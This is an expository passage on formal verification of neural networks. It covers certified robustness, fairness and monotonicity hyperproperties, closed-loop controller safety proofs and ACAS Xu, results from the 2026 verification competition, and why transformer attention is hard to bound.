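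Kaulen and colleagues also warn that published results tend to be too optimistic, because researchers commonly choose training settings by their performance on the test images and then report accuracy on the same images. When the team chose the settings on separate images instead, the trade-offs were worse in every case. They took these images from the training set, leaving a fifth less data for training, which may explain part of the drop.

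Certified accuracy also depends on the verifier. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six competition networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 timed out, using more than 800 hours of computation. A wider version of the 2/255 network has a standard accuracy of 85.37% but a certified accuracy of 60.28%, and 14.33% of its queries timed out, compared with 6.58% for the narrower network. If every undecided image were robust, certified accuracy would be 74.6% for the wider network and 72.6% for the narrower one. The wider network may therefore be more robust, even though its certified accuracy is almost 6 points lower.

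For CIFAR-10, Kaulen and colleagues found that reducing the verification time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds did not change which trade-offs were best. The total verification time at 2/255 fell from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. They argue that researchers should aim for networks that are quick to verify instead of using ever longer time limits to prove a few more images robust.

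The results are weaker for more varied images. Of the two competition networks for TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the one with the higher certified accuracy reaches 28.35% at a radius of only 1/255. Its standard accuracy is 41.89%.

### Camera motion and generated images

Many realistic changes alter pixels together. If a camera moves, thousands of pixels change, but a single number can describe the movement. A more natural query would vary that number and compute the pixels from it, instead of varying each pixel independently.

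Suppose the small network's inputs are two pixels, and a movement t between 0 and 1 gives x1 = 1 − t and x2 = t. Then x1 + x2 is always 1, so h1 is 1 and the output never falls below 1. To verify this, one can add a layer in front of the network that computes x1 and x2 from t. A verifier can treat the combined network, whose only input is t, like any other network. If the query instead requires only that each pixel lie between 0 and 1, it also allows (0, 0), where the output is 0. This violation is spurious because no movement produces that image.

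The MetaRoom benchmark in the competition concerns robots that recognise 20 types of indoor object. Its developers built detailed three-dimensional maps of rooms, from which they can calculate what a camera would see at each position. The camera either moves forwards and backwards along one axis or rotates around another, so one number describes its movement. However, the competition version records the lowest and highest value of each pixel over the movement and lets all 5,376 values vary independently, instead of putting the calculation in front of the network. A proof still covers the real movement, but a counterexample may be an image that no camera position produces.

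The movements are small, such as 0.00001 metres (a hundredth of a millimetre) or 0.00025 degrees in either direction. A moving robot's camera would shake far more than that. Since the movement has only one dimension, a user could cover a longer distance by checking adjacent ranges, with one query for each. One centimetre would take 500 queries, and one degree of rotation would take 2,000. This becomes impractical if the camera can move in several directions at once, because the number of ranges in each direction is multiplied by the number in every other.

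Some changes have no simple formula, but a generative model, which is a network that produces images from a few numbers, can represent them. In the competition's distribution-shift benchmark, the generative model receives a handwritten digit and a description of how to slant it, and an ordinary classifier then labels the resulting image. Of the combined network's 792 inputs, 784 encode the original digit and stay fixed, and the other eight describe the change. The verifier checks whether the classifier still recognises every digit the model can produce when these eight numbers stay within a small distance of typical values.

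Generative models can also describe whole scenes. In one benchmark, a model takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws a road with a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the property requires the estimate to stay close to the distance requested. The taxiway benchmark from the previous section also has a generative model in front of the controller. The combined network's four inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading, and two numbers for changes in the surroundings.

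This partly solves the problem of specifying conditions for camera images, because an engineer can write the conditions in terms of distances and angles instead of pixel brightness. But the proof covers only images that the model can produce, so it doesn't cover rain if the model never produces images with rain. There is also no specification for checking whether the model can produce every image it should.

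### Whether small-radius guarantees matter in practice

One objection to local robustness is that most real failures have little to do with tiny changes to test images. Fog can change every pixel by far more than 2/255. An attacker's sticker on a road sign changes only some of the pixels, but by a large amount. Even if a verifier proves robustness in a region around every test image, the next image a camera records will almost certainly lie outside all of those regions.

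Singh and colleagues accept that local properties are "not ideal". Global properties, which don't depend on a particular test input, would give stronger guarantees, but they are hard to write for images. Singh and colleagues mainly argue that local verification still covers infinitely many unseen inputs. They also use it to compare networks. If two versions of a network are equally accurate and efficient, they consider the one that satisfies more of the local properties less likely to misbehave in use. This is plausible if the properties resemble the changes that occur in practice, but the connection is less clear for tiny independent pixel changes.

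A user can also choose other regions. Those in one competition benchmark range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 values of a large photograph. A sticker covering 5 × 5 pixels has 784 possible positions in a CIFAR-10 image, and a user could check each position with a separate query that lets the 75 colour values there take any value. Such queries are much harder than small-radius ones because the changes are larger.

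For images outside the test set, a system could run the verifier on each image as it arrives and ask a person to check any decision the verifier can't prove stable. This is practical only if the proofs are fast, which is another reason to train networks for interval bounds. The verifier can't detect a decision that is stable but wrong.

A proof of robustness is not enough to show that a network recognises objects in a sensible way. Singh and colleagues describe a method that finds the most important parts of a robustness proof and shows which features of the image they depend on. For ordinary networks, the proofs relied on features that make little sense to people. Certified training removed these features but also lost some meaningful ones. Combining certified and adversarial training kept more of the meaningful features.

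The loss of accuracy is a more practical problem. Melis and colleagues compared their certified networks with the adversarially trained teachers. The attack in the table is AutoAttack, a strong, standard collection of attacks.

| Radius | Network | Correct on unchanged images | Correct after attack | Proven robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | none of 10 tried |
| 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
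| 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | none of 10 tried |
| 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The teachers did better on unchanged images and against the attack. The certified networks would do better only against a stronger attack that reduced the teacher's accuracy by at least another 7 points at 2/255 or 6 points at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues note that adversarially trained networks may be vulnerable to such attacks, but nobody knows whether one exists for these teachers. If attacks are rare and a mistake does little harm, a loss of 9 to 20 points of accuracy on unchanged images is hard to justify. The guarantee is more useful where an attacker can alter the image file directly and has a strong reason to look for a new attack.

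## Properties that relate several inputs or cover a controller's behaviour over time

Local robustness compares the inputs in a small region with one reference input whose correct class the user already knows. Some requirements have no reference input. For example, a bank may want to know that its credit network never treats two applicants differently just because one is a man and the other a woman. A counterexample to this requirement is a pair of applicants, and checking it means running the network on both. Computer scientists call a requirement that compares several runs a hyperproperty.

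Verifying a controller requires a different extension. A network that steers an aircraft runs repeatedly, and each decision changes the situation it faces next. A proof that the aircraft never collides must therefore cover the whole sequence of decisions.

### Comparing two runs

| Property | Inputs of the two runs | Required outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | one input is higher in the second run, the others are equal | the output is not lower in the second run |
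| Fairness | only a protected attribute, such as gender, differs | the same decision |
| Global robustness | any two inputs a small distance apart | the same decision, or nearly the same scores |
| Equivalence | the same input, given to two networks | the same decision, or nearly the same scores |

Equivalence is useful for checking whether a compressed network still behaves like the original. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, define versions of the other three. They study global properties because local ones guarantee nothing for inputs far from any known input. They consider this kind of fairness overly simple, because a developer can satisfy it by leaving the protected attribute out of the inputs. But the network may still infer the attribute from another input, such as an address.

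No useful classifier with continuous inputs can be globally robust in the literal sense. If the small network from the first section classifies an input as "high" when y exceeds 1, then (0.5, 0) is "low" and (0.501, 0) is "high". A similar pair exists wherever two classes meet. Boetius and Leue describe two ways to avoid this problem. The first limits how much the scores may change instead of requiring the decision to stay the same. For the small network, y changes by at most 2d when each input changes by at most d. The second adds a class that means "not robust here" and accepts any pair in which at least one input gets that class.

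### Turning a comparison into an ordinary query

To check a comparison with an ordinary verifier, one can build a larger network that contains two copies of the original. Boetius and Leue add a small network in front that produces the pair of inputs, and another at the end that checks the pair of outputs. For the property that y never falls when x1 rises and x2 stays the same, the construction is:

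1. The combined network has three inputs, a, b and x2, each between −1 and 1.
2. The part in front computes min(a, b) and max(a, b). ReLUs can do this exactly, since max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b).
3. One copy runs on min(a, b) and x2, and gives y. The other runs on max(a, b) and x2, and gives y′.
4. The part at the end computes y′ − y. The unwanted condition Q is y′ − y < 0.

Boetius and Leue prove that the combined network satisfies its ordinary property exactly when the original network satisfies the comparison.

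Their formula for monotonicity requires one input to be at least as high in the second run but lets all the other inputs differ freely, which is much stricter than intended. If x1 is 0 in both runs, each run's x1 is at least as high as the other's, so y would have to be the same for every x2. The small network gives 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (0, 1), so it would fail even though y never falls when x1 alone rises. Giving both copies the same x2, as in step 3, fixes this.

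### Why the second copy makes proofs harder

The two copies have four unstable neurons instead of two, which raises the maximum number of cases from 4 to 16. A second copy always squares this maximum. Two copies of an ACAS Xu network have 600 hidden neurons. For global robustness they also have 10 inputs instead of 5, so halving every range gives 1,024 pieces instead of 32. These properties also concern the whole input space, where many more neurons are unstable than in a small region. For fairness, two copies are enough to compare any two values of the protected attribute, but Boetius and Leue use one copy for each value, so they use five copies for an attribute with five values.

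Bounding the copies separately also loses the connection between them. The exact range of y is 0 to 2 in both copies, so comparing the ranges shows only that y′ − y is at least −2. Linear bounds on the difference also give a lower bound of −2, because the upper lines for h1 and h2 each allow an error of 1.

Comparing corresponding neurons makes the proof easy. Since x1 is at least as high in the second run and x2 is the same, both hidden neurons receive at least as much input as in the first run and so output at least as much. It follows that y′ ≥ y, without any splitting. Equivalence proofs can use the same idea. Suppose a compressed version of the small network computes h1 as ReLU(1.01·x1 + x2). A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input, so the two networks differ by at most 0.01. Bounding each network separately with intervals would allow a difference of about 4. Boetius and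 Leue acknowledge that their general construction does not remove the need for specialised methods that encode the two copies together.

### Ignoring decisions the network is unsure about

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, make global robustness achievable by using the network's confidence, which is the highest probability that the softmax gives to any class. For a chosen threshold κ, they require the following of every pair of inputs:

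If x′ is close to x and the confidence at x is above κ, then x and x′ get the same class.

Two inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary are then acceptable as long as the network is unsure about both. The fairness version requires x′ to differ from x in the protected attribute.

They check this with two copies of the network in Marabou. Marabou only accepts functions made of straight pieces, so they need an abstraction of the softmax. For a network with n classes, let z be the score of one class and m the highest score among the others. The probability of that class satisfies

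σ(z − m − log(n − 1)) ≤ probability ≤ σ(z − m),

where σ is the sigmoid. With two classes the logarithm is 0, so both sides are equal and the formula is exact. The method then replaces the sigmoid with 35 straight pieces that differ from it by at most δ = 0.005. The resulting error in the confidence is at most

(n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)² + 2δ.

Without the small term 2δ, the error is 0 for two classes, 0.17 for three, 0.33 for five and 0.5 for ten. To guarantee the property above κ, the verifier has to prove it for approximate confidences above κ minus this error. The soundness proof also requires the approximate confidence to exceed 0.5. With ten classes, even guaranteeing the property above a real confidence of 0.99 would mean proving it for approximate confidences above 0.49, which is below that limit. Because the error grows with the number of classes, Athavale and colleagues limit the method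 to networks with two to five classes.

They tested four networks with up to 50 neurons, trained on data about people. A credit-risk network was globally robust above a confidence of 0.75 but had counterexamples below 0.7. It was also fair with respect to gender and age at a threshold of 0.5, and each of these proofs took about 11 seconds. A network trained on COMPAS data, which concern the risk that a defendant will reoffend, violated fairness for gender at every threshold they tried. For ethnicity, they found counterexamples at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.99, and proved fairness only at 0.999, which took almost three hours. The real network's confidence in one counterexample was 0.969, so it is unfair at thresholds below that, and thresholds between 0.969 and 0.999 remain undecided.

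Athavale and colleagues also report that the other two networks, which predict income and bar exam results, are robust when their confidence is above 0.5. Both networks have two classes, so their confidence is never below 0.5 and the guarantee covers practically every input. But Athavale and colleagues point out that, without an exception for unsure decisions, only a network that gives every input the same label can be globally robust. The income network may come close to doing this. Its accuracy is 77%, and about 76% of the people in the dataset have the lower income, so always predicting "lower" would be almost as accurate.

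### Several networks in one query

Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the competition's file format, allows only one network with one input and one output. To check a property that compares copies of a network, users had to merge the copies into a single network file. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, object that merging prevents verifiers from sharing bounds between the copies. It also means that users verify a different file from the one that will run in practice.

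The new version lets a query declare several networks, each with its own inputs and outputs. For the monotonicity example, a user would declare the small network, then a second one as "equal-to" the first. The user would then give the input ranges and state that x1 is at least as high in the second network, that x2 is the same in both, and that the second network's output is lower. The keyword "isomorphic-to" declares a network with the same structure as another. Queries can also refer to hidden layers and specify the type of number each network uses.

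Two benchmarks in the 2026 competition use the new format to compare ACAS Xu networks. Ladner and colleagues had not yet received descriptions of either benchmark when they wrote their report, so the names are the main clue to what the queries test. The table shows how many properties each tool proved and how many it found violated.

| Tool | Monotonic ACAS Xu (50 queries) | Isomorphic ACAS Xu (50 queries) |
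|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 proven, 50 violated | 46 proven, 4 violated |
| PyRAT | 0 proven, 50 violated | 40 proven, 0 violated |
| Vibecheck | 0 proven, 50 violated | 34 proven, 4 violated |
| CORA | 0 proven, 47 violated | 28 proven, 4 violated |

Every monotonicity property in that benchmark is false, so it tests only whether verifiers can find counterexamples and provides no evidence that they can prove monotonicity for networks of this size. The violations aren't necessarily faults, because there is no obvious reason for an advisory's score to only rise or only fall as an input increases.

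The isomorphic benchmark, which seems to compare nearly identical networks, is more informative. Its results show that tools can prove at least some properties of two ACAS Xu networks at once. The tools' results also differ much more here than on single networks. CORA solved 184 of the 186 ordinary ACAS Xu queries but only 32 of the 50 in this benchmark.

### One cycle of a controller

Suppose the small network drives a vehicle towards a wall. The input x1 is the distance to the wall, and x2 is the slope of the floor, which never changes. Each second, the vehicle moves forward by a quarter of y. It starts with x1 between 0.5 and 1 and x2 between −0.25 and 0.25, and x1 must never become negative.

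Set-based reachability follows all possible journeys at once. One cycle works as follows:

1. Take the set of states the vehicle can be in.
2. Pass this set through the network. Here both hidden neurons are always active, so y = 2·x1.
3. Apply the vehicle's motion. The new distance is x1 − 0.25·y = 0.5·x1, which lies between 0.25 and 0.5.
4. Check whether the new set contains an unsafe state. If it doesn't, use it as the starting set for the next cycle.

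Step 3 is exact because the calculation remembers that y depends on x1. Intervals forget this. They put y between 0.5 and 2.5, then combine the shortest distance with the longest movement and get 0.5 − 0.625 = −0.125. This false alarm also affects the next cycle, which starts from a set that is already too large. Zonotopes keep the connection and do much better:

| After | Real distances | Zonotopes | Intervals |
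|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.5 | −0.13 to 0.88 |
| 2 seconds | 0.125 to 0.25 | 0.125 to 0.25 | −0.69 to 0.88 |
| 3 seconds | 0.031 to 0.125 | 0.025 to 0.15 | −1.25 to 0.88 |
| 4 seconds | −0.039 to 0.063 | −0.055 to 0.102 | −1.81 to 0.88 |

The real set shrinks in each of the first three seconds and widens only slightly in the fourth, but the interval set grows every second. The zonotopes are exact until the third cycle, when both neurons become unstable and each adds an error, but they still prove that the vehicle is safe for three seconds.

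The vehicle can actually hit the wall in the fourth second. If it starts at a distance of 0.5 on a slope of 0.25, it moves forward by 0.25, 0.125, 0.094 and 0.070 in successive seconds. Each movement is shorter than the last and looks reasonable alone, but together they exceed 0.5. The proof for three seconds was correct, but nothing in it indicated the collision.

Real systems are harder to analyse. They move continuously, so the analysis also has to cover the states between decisions. An ACAS Xu network chooses one of five advisories, and if a set of states could lead to more than one, the analysis has to follow each. Ten decisions in a row could produce almost 10 million sequences of advisories. CORA and NNV, two tools from the competition, also support closed-loop analysis.

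### Proving a certificate instead

A certificate is a function of the state that makes it unnecessary to follow the system step by step. A barrier certificate B has to meet three conditions:

- B is positive in every unsafe state.
- B is zero or negative in every starting state.
- If B is zero or negative now, it is still zero or negative after the next step.

Together, these conditions imply that the system never reaches an unsafe state, however long it runs. For the vehicle on a level floor, B = −x1 satisfies them. Each step halves the distance, so a nonnegative distance stays nonnegative. On a slope of 0.25, the third condition fails because the vehicle still moves forward by 0.0625 at x1 = 0.

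A Lyapunov function V shows that a system settles at a target. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. On the level floor, V = x1 shows that the vehicle approaches the wall and comes to rest there.

For complicated systems, developers can train a neural network to serve as the certificate and then verify it. The combined network contains the controller, the system's motion and two copies of the certificate, one for the current state and one for the next. The query covers only one step, but it must cover the whole region where the guarantee should hold.

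The 2026 competition had two benchmarks of this kind:

| | Cersyve | LSNC-ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | safety certificate | Lyapunov function |
| Inputs | 2–6 | 6 |
| Parameters per network | 1,000–4,000 | 275 |
| Queries | 12 | 80 |
| Proven | 6 | 68 |
| Violated | 6 | 12 |
| Tools that solved every query | 3 | 2 |

Cersyve checks two conditions over the entire bounded state space. The states that the certificate marks as safe must satisfy the safety constraints, and the system must never leave that set. Its developers provide an initial and a fine-tuned certificate for each control task. The even split between proofs and violations would make sense if only the fine-tuned certificates were correct, but Ladner and colleagues do not report results separately for the two types.

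LSNC-ReLU concerns a controller for a quadrotor, a small four-rotor aircraft, moving in two dimensions. Its network is far smaller than an ACAS Xu network, which has 13,000 parameters, but only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of its properties. PyRAT and NNV found some violations but proved no properties. Each query had a time limit of less than 30 seconds, so the other tools might have proved some properties with longer runs.

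Each LSNC-ReLU query covers a randomly chosen ring of states in which V lies between two values. The 68 proofs therefore guarantee stability only if the proven rings, together with other proofs, cover the whole region. A violation shows that the certificate fails somewhere, but the controller may still be stable, and another certificate might prove it. The benchmark replaces the quadrotor's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them. To apply the result to a real quadrotor, an engineer would have to account for the difference between the network and the equations.

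### ACAS Xu in closed loop

The ten ACAS Xu properties restrict single decisions, but the system's purpose is to prevent collisions. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) directly examines whether it does. The paper assumes perfect sensors, aircraft that follow each advisory instantly and turn ideally, and an intruder that only flies straight, all of which favour the system.

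Their method works backwards from a collision:

1. Round the state that the networks receive to a grid, so that only finitely many inputs can occur.
2. Take the states in which the aircraft collide, and compute which states could lead to them one step earlier under the advisories that the networks give.
3. Repeat this for the earlier states. If every chain ends before it reaches a possible starting state, the system is safe.
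4. If a chain does reach a starting state, it may exist only because of the rounding, so make the grid finer and try again.

Bak and Tran refined the grid until they found collisions that also occur with the original networks, without rounding. The prototype is therefore unsafe even under favourable assumptions. This result does not establish how often such collisions would happen, and it applies to the early prototype rather than a certified system.

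Katz and colleagues had proved most of their properties for networks from the same prototype. The two results do not contradict each other, because a rule that forbids "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead does not require the network to choose a sharp enough turn or to keep turning afterwards. A series of decisions that each satisfy the rule can still end in a collision, as with the vehicle and the wall.

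Adding more rules of this type would solve the problem only if someone could show that together they prevent every collision. A barrier certificate provides such an argument. Its third condition also concerns a single step, but is strong enough to cover all later ones.

### Taxiing with generated camera images

If a controller uses camera images, closed-loop analysis must also account for what the camera could see in every state. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) analysed a controller that steers an aircraft along the ground. They put a generative model in front of the controller to produce the camera image for each position, so the combined network has only a few inputs and existing closed-loop tools could analyse it. They proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and guides it towards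 the centre.

The competition's taxiing benchmark uses the same combined network but checks a narrower property. Its developers approximated the controller with a set of linear formulas, each covering one region of states with a margin for error. A closed-loop analysis can use these formulas instead of the network if the network's output always stays within the margin. Verifiers proved this for 59 of the 60 queries and found a violation in the other. In that region, the developers would have to widen the margin before relying on the formula.

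The guarantee that the aircraft stays on the runway depends on assumptions that the verifier can't check. The model of the aircraft's motion has to be accurate, the aircraft has to taxi at a steady speed, and the generative model has to produce every image that matters. The competition version limits the two inputs that describe the surroundings to between −0.8 and 0.8, so a proof doesn't cover images generated from values outside that range. Sydney Katz and colleagues used samples to measure how well their model captures the range of plausible images, but samples can miss rare ones.

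Gaps in the generated images matter more over time than for a single decision, because the proof assumes that the model covers every image along the way. Suppose each real image has a 99% chance of being covered, independently of the others, and the controller uses one image per second. The chance that the model covers all 60 images in a minute of taxiing is then about 55%. An uncovered image may be harmless, but the proof no longer rules out that the controller reacts to it by steering the aircraft off the runway.

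## How network size and architecture limit verification

In 2026, verifiers proved properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters but failed on many queries about networks with about 70,000. The number of parameters alone is therefore a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Difficulty depends more on how many inputs vary, how many neurons are unstable, how deep the network is and how wide a margin the property has. It also depends on the kinds of operations the network uses, and those in language models are among the hardest to bound.

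### Large networks and small ones

The table compares α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, with SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that never splits a query. It covers seven of the competition's benchmarks, using results from Ladner and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Inputs that vary | Queries | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
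| Large photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | one pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Generated road scenes | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 21 | 20 | 0 |
| Artificial two-input networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 | 33 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 45 | 36 | 0 |
| Malware | 0.1–1.5 million | about 4,000 | 150 | 150 | 149 |
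| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 |

Four tools proved 15 of the 18 properties of VGG16, a convolutional network, in about a minute or less per property. α,β-CROWN also proved the other three, but needed about 18 minutes for each. Vibecheck proved one of those three, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved none. The competition report doesn't list how many pixels each query changes, so it is unclear whether the three slow queries are the ones that change the most. A query about a single pixel can be quick because most neurons in the first layers then receive a fixed value, which leaves the verifier little to bound there, however many weights the network has.

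The artificial networks have only two inputs, so a verifier can divide the input region into small pieces. Their parameter count is also misleading, because most of the weights are zero.

The traffic-sign networks are harder to verify than their size suggests. They round many of their internal values to −1 or 1, so a tiny change in a neuron's input can make its output jump. No tool proved any of the 45 properties. α,β-CROWN found violations of 36. If the results list the queries for each image in order of radius, eight of the nine unsolved properties have the smallest radius, which makes them the most likely to be true.

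The vision transformers use attention, the mechanism behind large language models. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed this benchmark, kept them small, with two or three layers, and replaced layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, with batch normalisation. Layer normalisation divides by a quantity that depends on the input, whereas batch normalisation uses fixed numbers after training, so a verifier can treat it as a linear step. The networks classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. A property holds if changing every colour value by up to 1/255 cannot alter the network's answer. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties, Vibecheck 111 and PyRAT 70.

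The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 benchmark instances, in about a second each, including dozens that no other tool could prove. The benchmark is badly suited to checking this result because its developers had removed the images for which they could find an attack, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, so its result needs independent confirmation.

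The comparison between VGG16 and the transformers is not entirely fair. The α,β-CROWN team removed the transformer queries that simple linear bounds could already prove, while the description of the VGG16 benchmark mentions no such filter, so that benchmark may include easier queries. The results still show that a proof can succeed on a very large network and fail on a very small one.

### Making a network harder without changing what it computes

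The Relusplitter benchmark shows that a network can become harder to verify even when its function stays the same. It rewrites the network in an existing query so that some stable neurons become unstable.

The small network from the first section can illustrate the idea. If x1 lies between 0.5 and 1 and x2 between −0.25 and 0.25, both hidden neurons are stable and y = 2·x1, which is at most 2. Within this region, we can replace h1 with

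0.75 + ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.75) − ReLU(0.75 − x1 − x2)

and h2 with the same expression using x1 − x2. The output is still exactly 2·x1, but the network now has four unstable neurons instead of none. Linear bounds give y ≤ x1 + 1.25, so the proven limit rises from 2 to 2.25.

α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 Relusplitter queries, which include both original and rewritten networks. PyRAT solved 94 and SuperSimple 52.

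Depth makes approximation errors worse. If every layer can double an error, an error of 0.1 can grow to 6.4 after six more layers. Verification could still succeed for a property with a margin of 10, but a property with a margin of 1 would need a more exact method.

### How the 2026 competition worked

Eleven teams entered 13 tools. The 30 benchmarks contained 3,618 queries about 553 networks. Participants voted on the benchmarks, and the 24 that at least half of them supported formed the main track, with 3,373 queries. The other six formed an extended track. The organisers ran all the tools on rented computers of equal cost.

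Each tool earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The organisers then scaled the totals for each benchmark so that the best tool got 100. A benchmark with 12 queries therefore counted as much as one with 1,080, and the highest possible score in the main track was 2,400. Speed did not affect the score as long as the tool finished in time.

| Place | Tool | Score | Properties proven | Violations found |
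|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |

The top three tools also took the top three places in the extended track. α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the queries in the main track, but this figure depends heavily on which queries people submitted. Some teams removed the easy ones, and others adjusted theirs to fit the time limit.

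Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created Vibecheck, a new verifier, in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent, using mostly the model Opus 4.8. Vibecheck mainly combines known techniques, including zonotopes, star sets, integer programming and linear bounds with optimised slopes, and adds a fast case-splitting solver that its developers think may be new. Its success suggests that building a strong verifier now takes much less programming work, but it doesn't show that an AI agent could have done this without experts. Bak had already developed the verifier nnenum, which came eleventh, and had helped create several of the benchmarks.

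SuperSimple solved 46% of the competition's main track using only an attack and linear bounds, so nearly half of the track was easy. It found 85% as many violations as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, so the more sophisticated methods help mainly with proofs. More than half of its correct answers came from one benchmark about sentences, which supplied almost a third of all the queries.

Konstantin Kaulen wrote SuperSimple partly to identify benchmarks that no longer distinguish good tools from basic ones. By that standard, the malware benchmark is largely solved. SuperSimple proved nothing on the benchmark of photographs in 100 classes, but that result is less informative because the benchmark's developers had removed the queries that basic linear bounds could prove.

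### Why attention is hard to bound

A transformer represents each word, or each patch of an image, as a list of numbers. Attention combines these lists in three steps:

1. It computes a score for each pair of words by multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products.
2. Softmax turns the scores for each word into positive weights that add up to 1.
3. The output for that word is a weighted average of a third set of lists.

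All of these lists depend on the input, so steps 1 and 3 multiply uncertain values together. The ReLU networks in earlier sections multiply uncertain values only by fixed weights, which adds no error to linear bounds.

Suppose two quantities q and k both lie between −1 and 1. Their product satisfies

−1 − q − k ≤ q·k ≤ 1 + q − k.

At q = k = 0 the product is 0, but these bounds allow anything from −1 to 1. If q and k are always equal, the product is q² and can never be negative, but bounds that treat them separately still allow negative values. Splitting each range in half reduces the largest error to a quarter but creates four cases, and one attention score may add up dozens of such products. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) identifies these products as a major influence on verification results because they occur throughout attention.

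Softmax causes further errors if a verifier bounds each weight separately. Suppose attention averages the values 0, 1 and 3, and each of their scores lies between 0 and 1. The weights on 1 and 3 can each be as high as 0.58, so the verifier computes a maximum output of 0.58·1 + 0.58·3, or about 2.3. But they can't both be that high, because the weights have to add up to 1.

Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, showed how to find the exact maximum. Raising a score pulls the average towards the corresponding value. To maximise the average, one should therefore raise the scores of all values above it and lower the rest. The average isn't known in advance, but after sorting the values one only has to try each possible dividing line:

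| Values with the highest score | Average |
|---|---|
| none, or all three | 1.33 |
| 3 only | 1.94 |
| 1 and 3 | 1.69 |

The exact maximum is 1.94. For 1,000 words, this method checks about 1,000 combinations instead of 2^1000. Rezazadeh and Davoodi prove that no sound method can get a tighter bound from the range of each score alone. A tighter bound requires information about how the scores depend on each other or on the values. They report that their bound let a linear verifier prove more properties of small image networks with attention.

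Another approach limits how much the attention weights can change. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) proves that for a small change in the scores, the total change in the weights is at most half the range of the score changes (the largest minus the smallest). Each weight changes in proportion to how far its score's change is from the weighted average change. The sizes of the weight changes therefore add up to an average deviation, which can't exceed half the range. The limit also holds for larger changes, because they can be divided into small steps. If every score moves by at most 0.1 in either direction, the range is at most 0.2, so the weights change by at most 0.1 in total.

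### What verifiers have proven about sentences

The competition's benchmark about sentences, safeNLP, concerns two tasks for chatbots. One is to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other is to recognise medical questions. Its developers prepared the queries in four steps:

1. They took a sentence that the classifier should recognise and produced variations with the same meaning. Some had changed letters or words, and a language model rephrased others.
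2. A separate network, Sentence-BERT, turned each variation into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The benchmark uses 30 numbers per sentence.
3. They drew the smallest box that contains all of these embeddings.
4. The query asks whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

The classifier has one hidden layer of 128 neurons and about 4,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck answered all 1,080 queries. The property holds in 418 of them and fails in 662.

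These proofs cover only the small classifier, not the Sentence-BERT model that produces its input embeddings. A new rewording may therefore have an embedding outside the verified box, where the proofs guarantee nothing. A violation may also be an embedding that matches no real sentence. The developers suggest using verified classifiers as filters in front of larger systems. Such a filter could reliably recognise certain questions, but the chatbot behind it could still answer them dishonestly.

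### Larger language models and weaker guarantees

For larger language models, researchers have tried methods that offer less than a sound proof. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) starts from explanations of what a network's internal parts compute. These explanations often rest on single inputs, and the method tries to extend them to all nearby inputs. It builds a zonotope from the rate at which each output changes with each input, with a safety factor to allow for error.

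The tests covered BERT-tiny, which has 4.4 million parameters, and GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and predicts the next word or part of a word. Each test allowed slight changes to an input, within one of three radii. With a factor of 1.5, some of the method's guarantees were wrong. With a factor of 2, the tests found no wrong guarantees in 450 combinations of input and radius, but at one radius the share of successful guarantees fell from 54% to 40%.

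A sound method needs no such factor, because a theorem covers every case. Here, the evidence came from random samples and attacks. For BERT-tiny, each case was tested with 2,000 random samples and a short series of attacks, which could miss a rare violation. Even if the 450 cases were independent and the method had given a guarantee in all of them, finding no errors would be consistent with an error rate of up to about 0.7%. The actual evidence is weaker, because the cases come from only 150 inputs and the method often gave no guarantee.

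Probabilistic guarantees allow for rare failures. The verifiers NNV and n2v can compute them with conformal prediction, a statistical method that works for networks of any design. In its simplest form, the method runs the network on 999 random inputs and records the highest output. If a new input comes from the same source, each of the 1,000 inputs is equally likely to give the highest output, so the chance that the new one exceeds the recorded maximum is at most 1 in 1,000.

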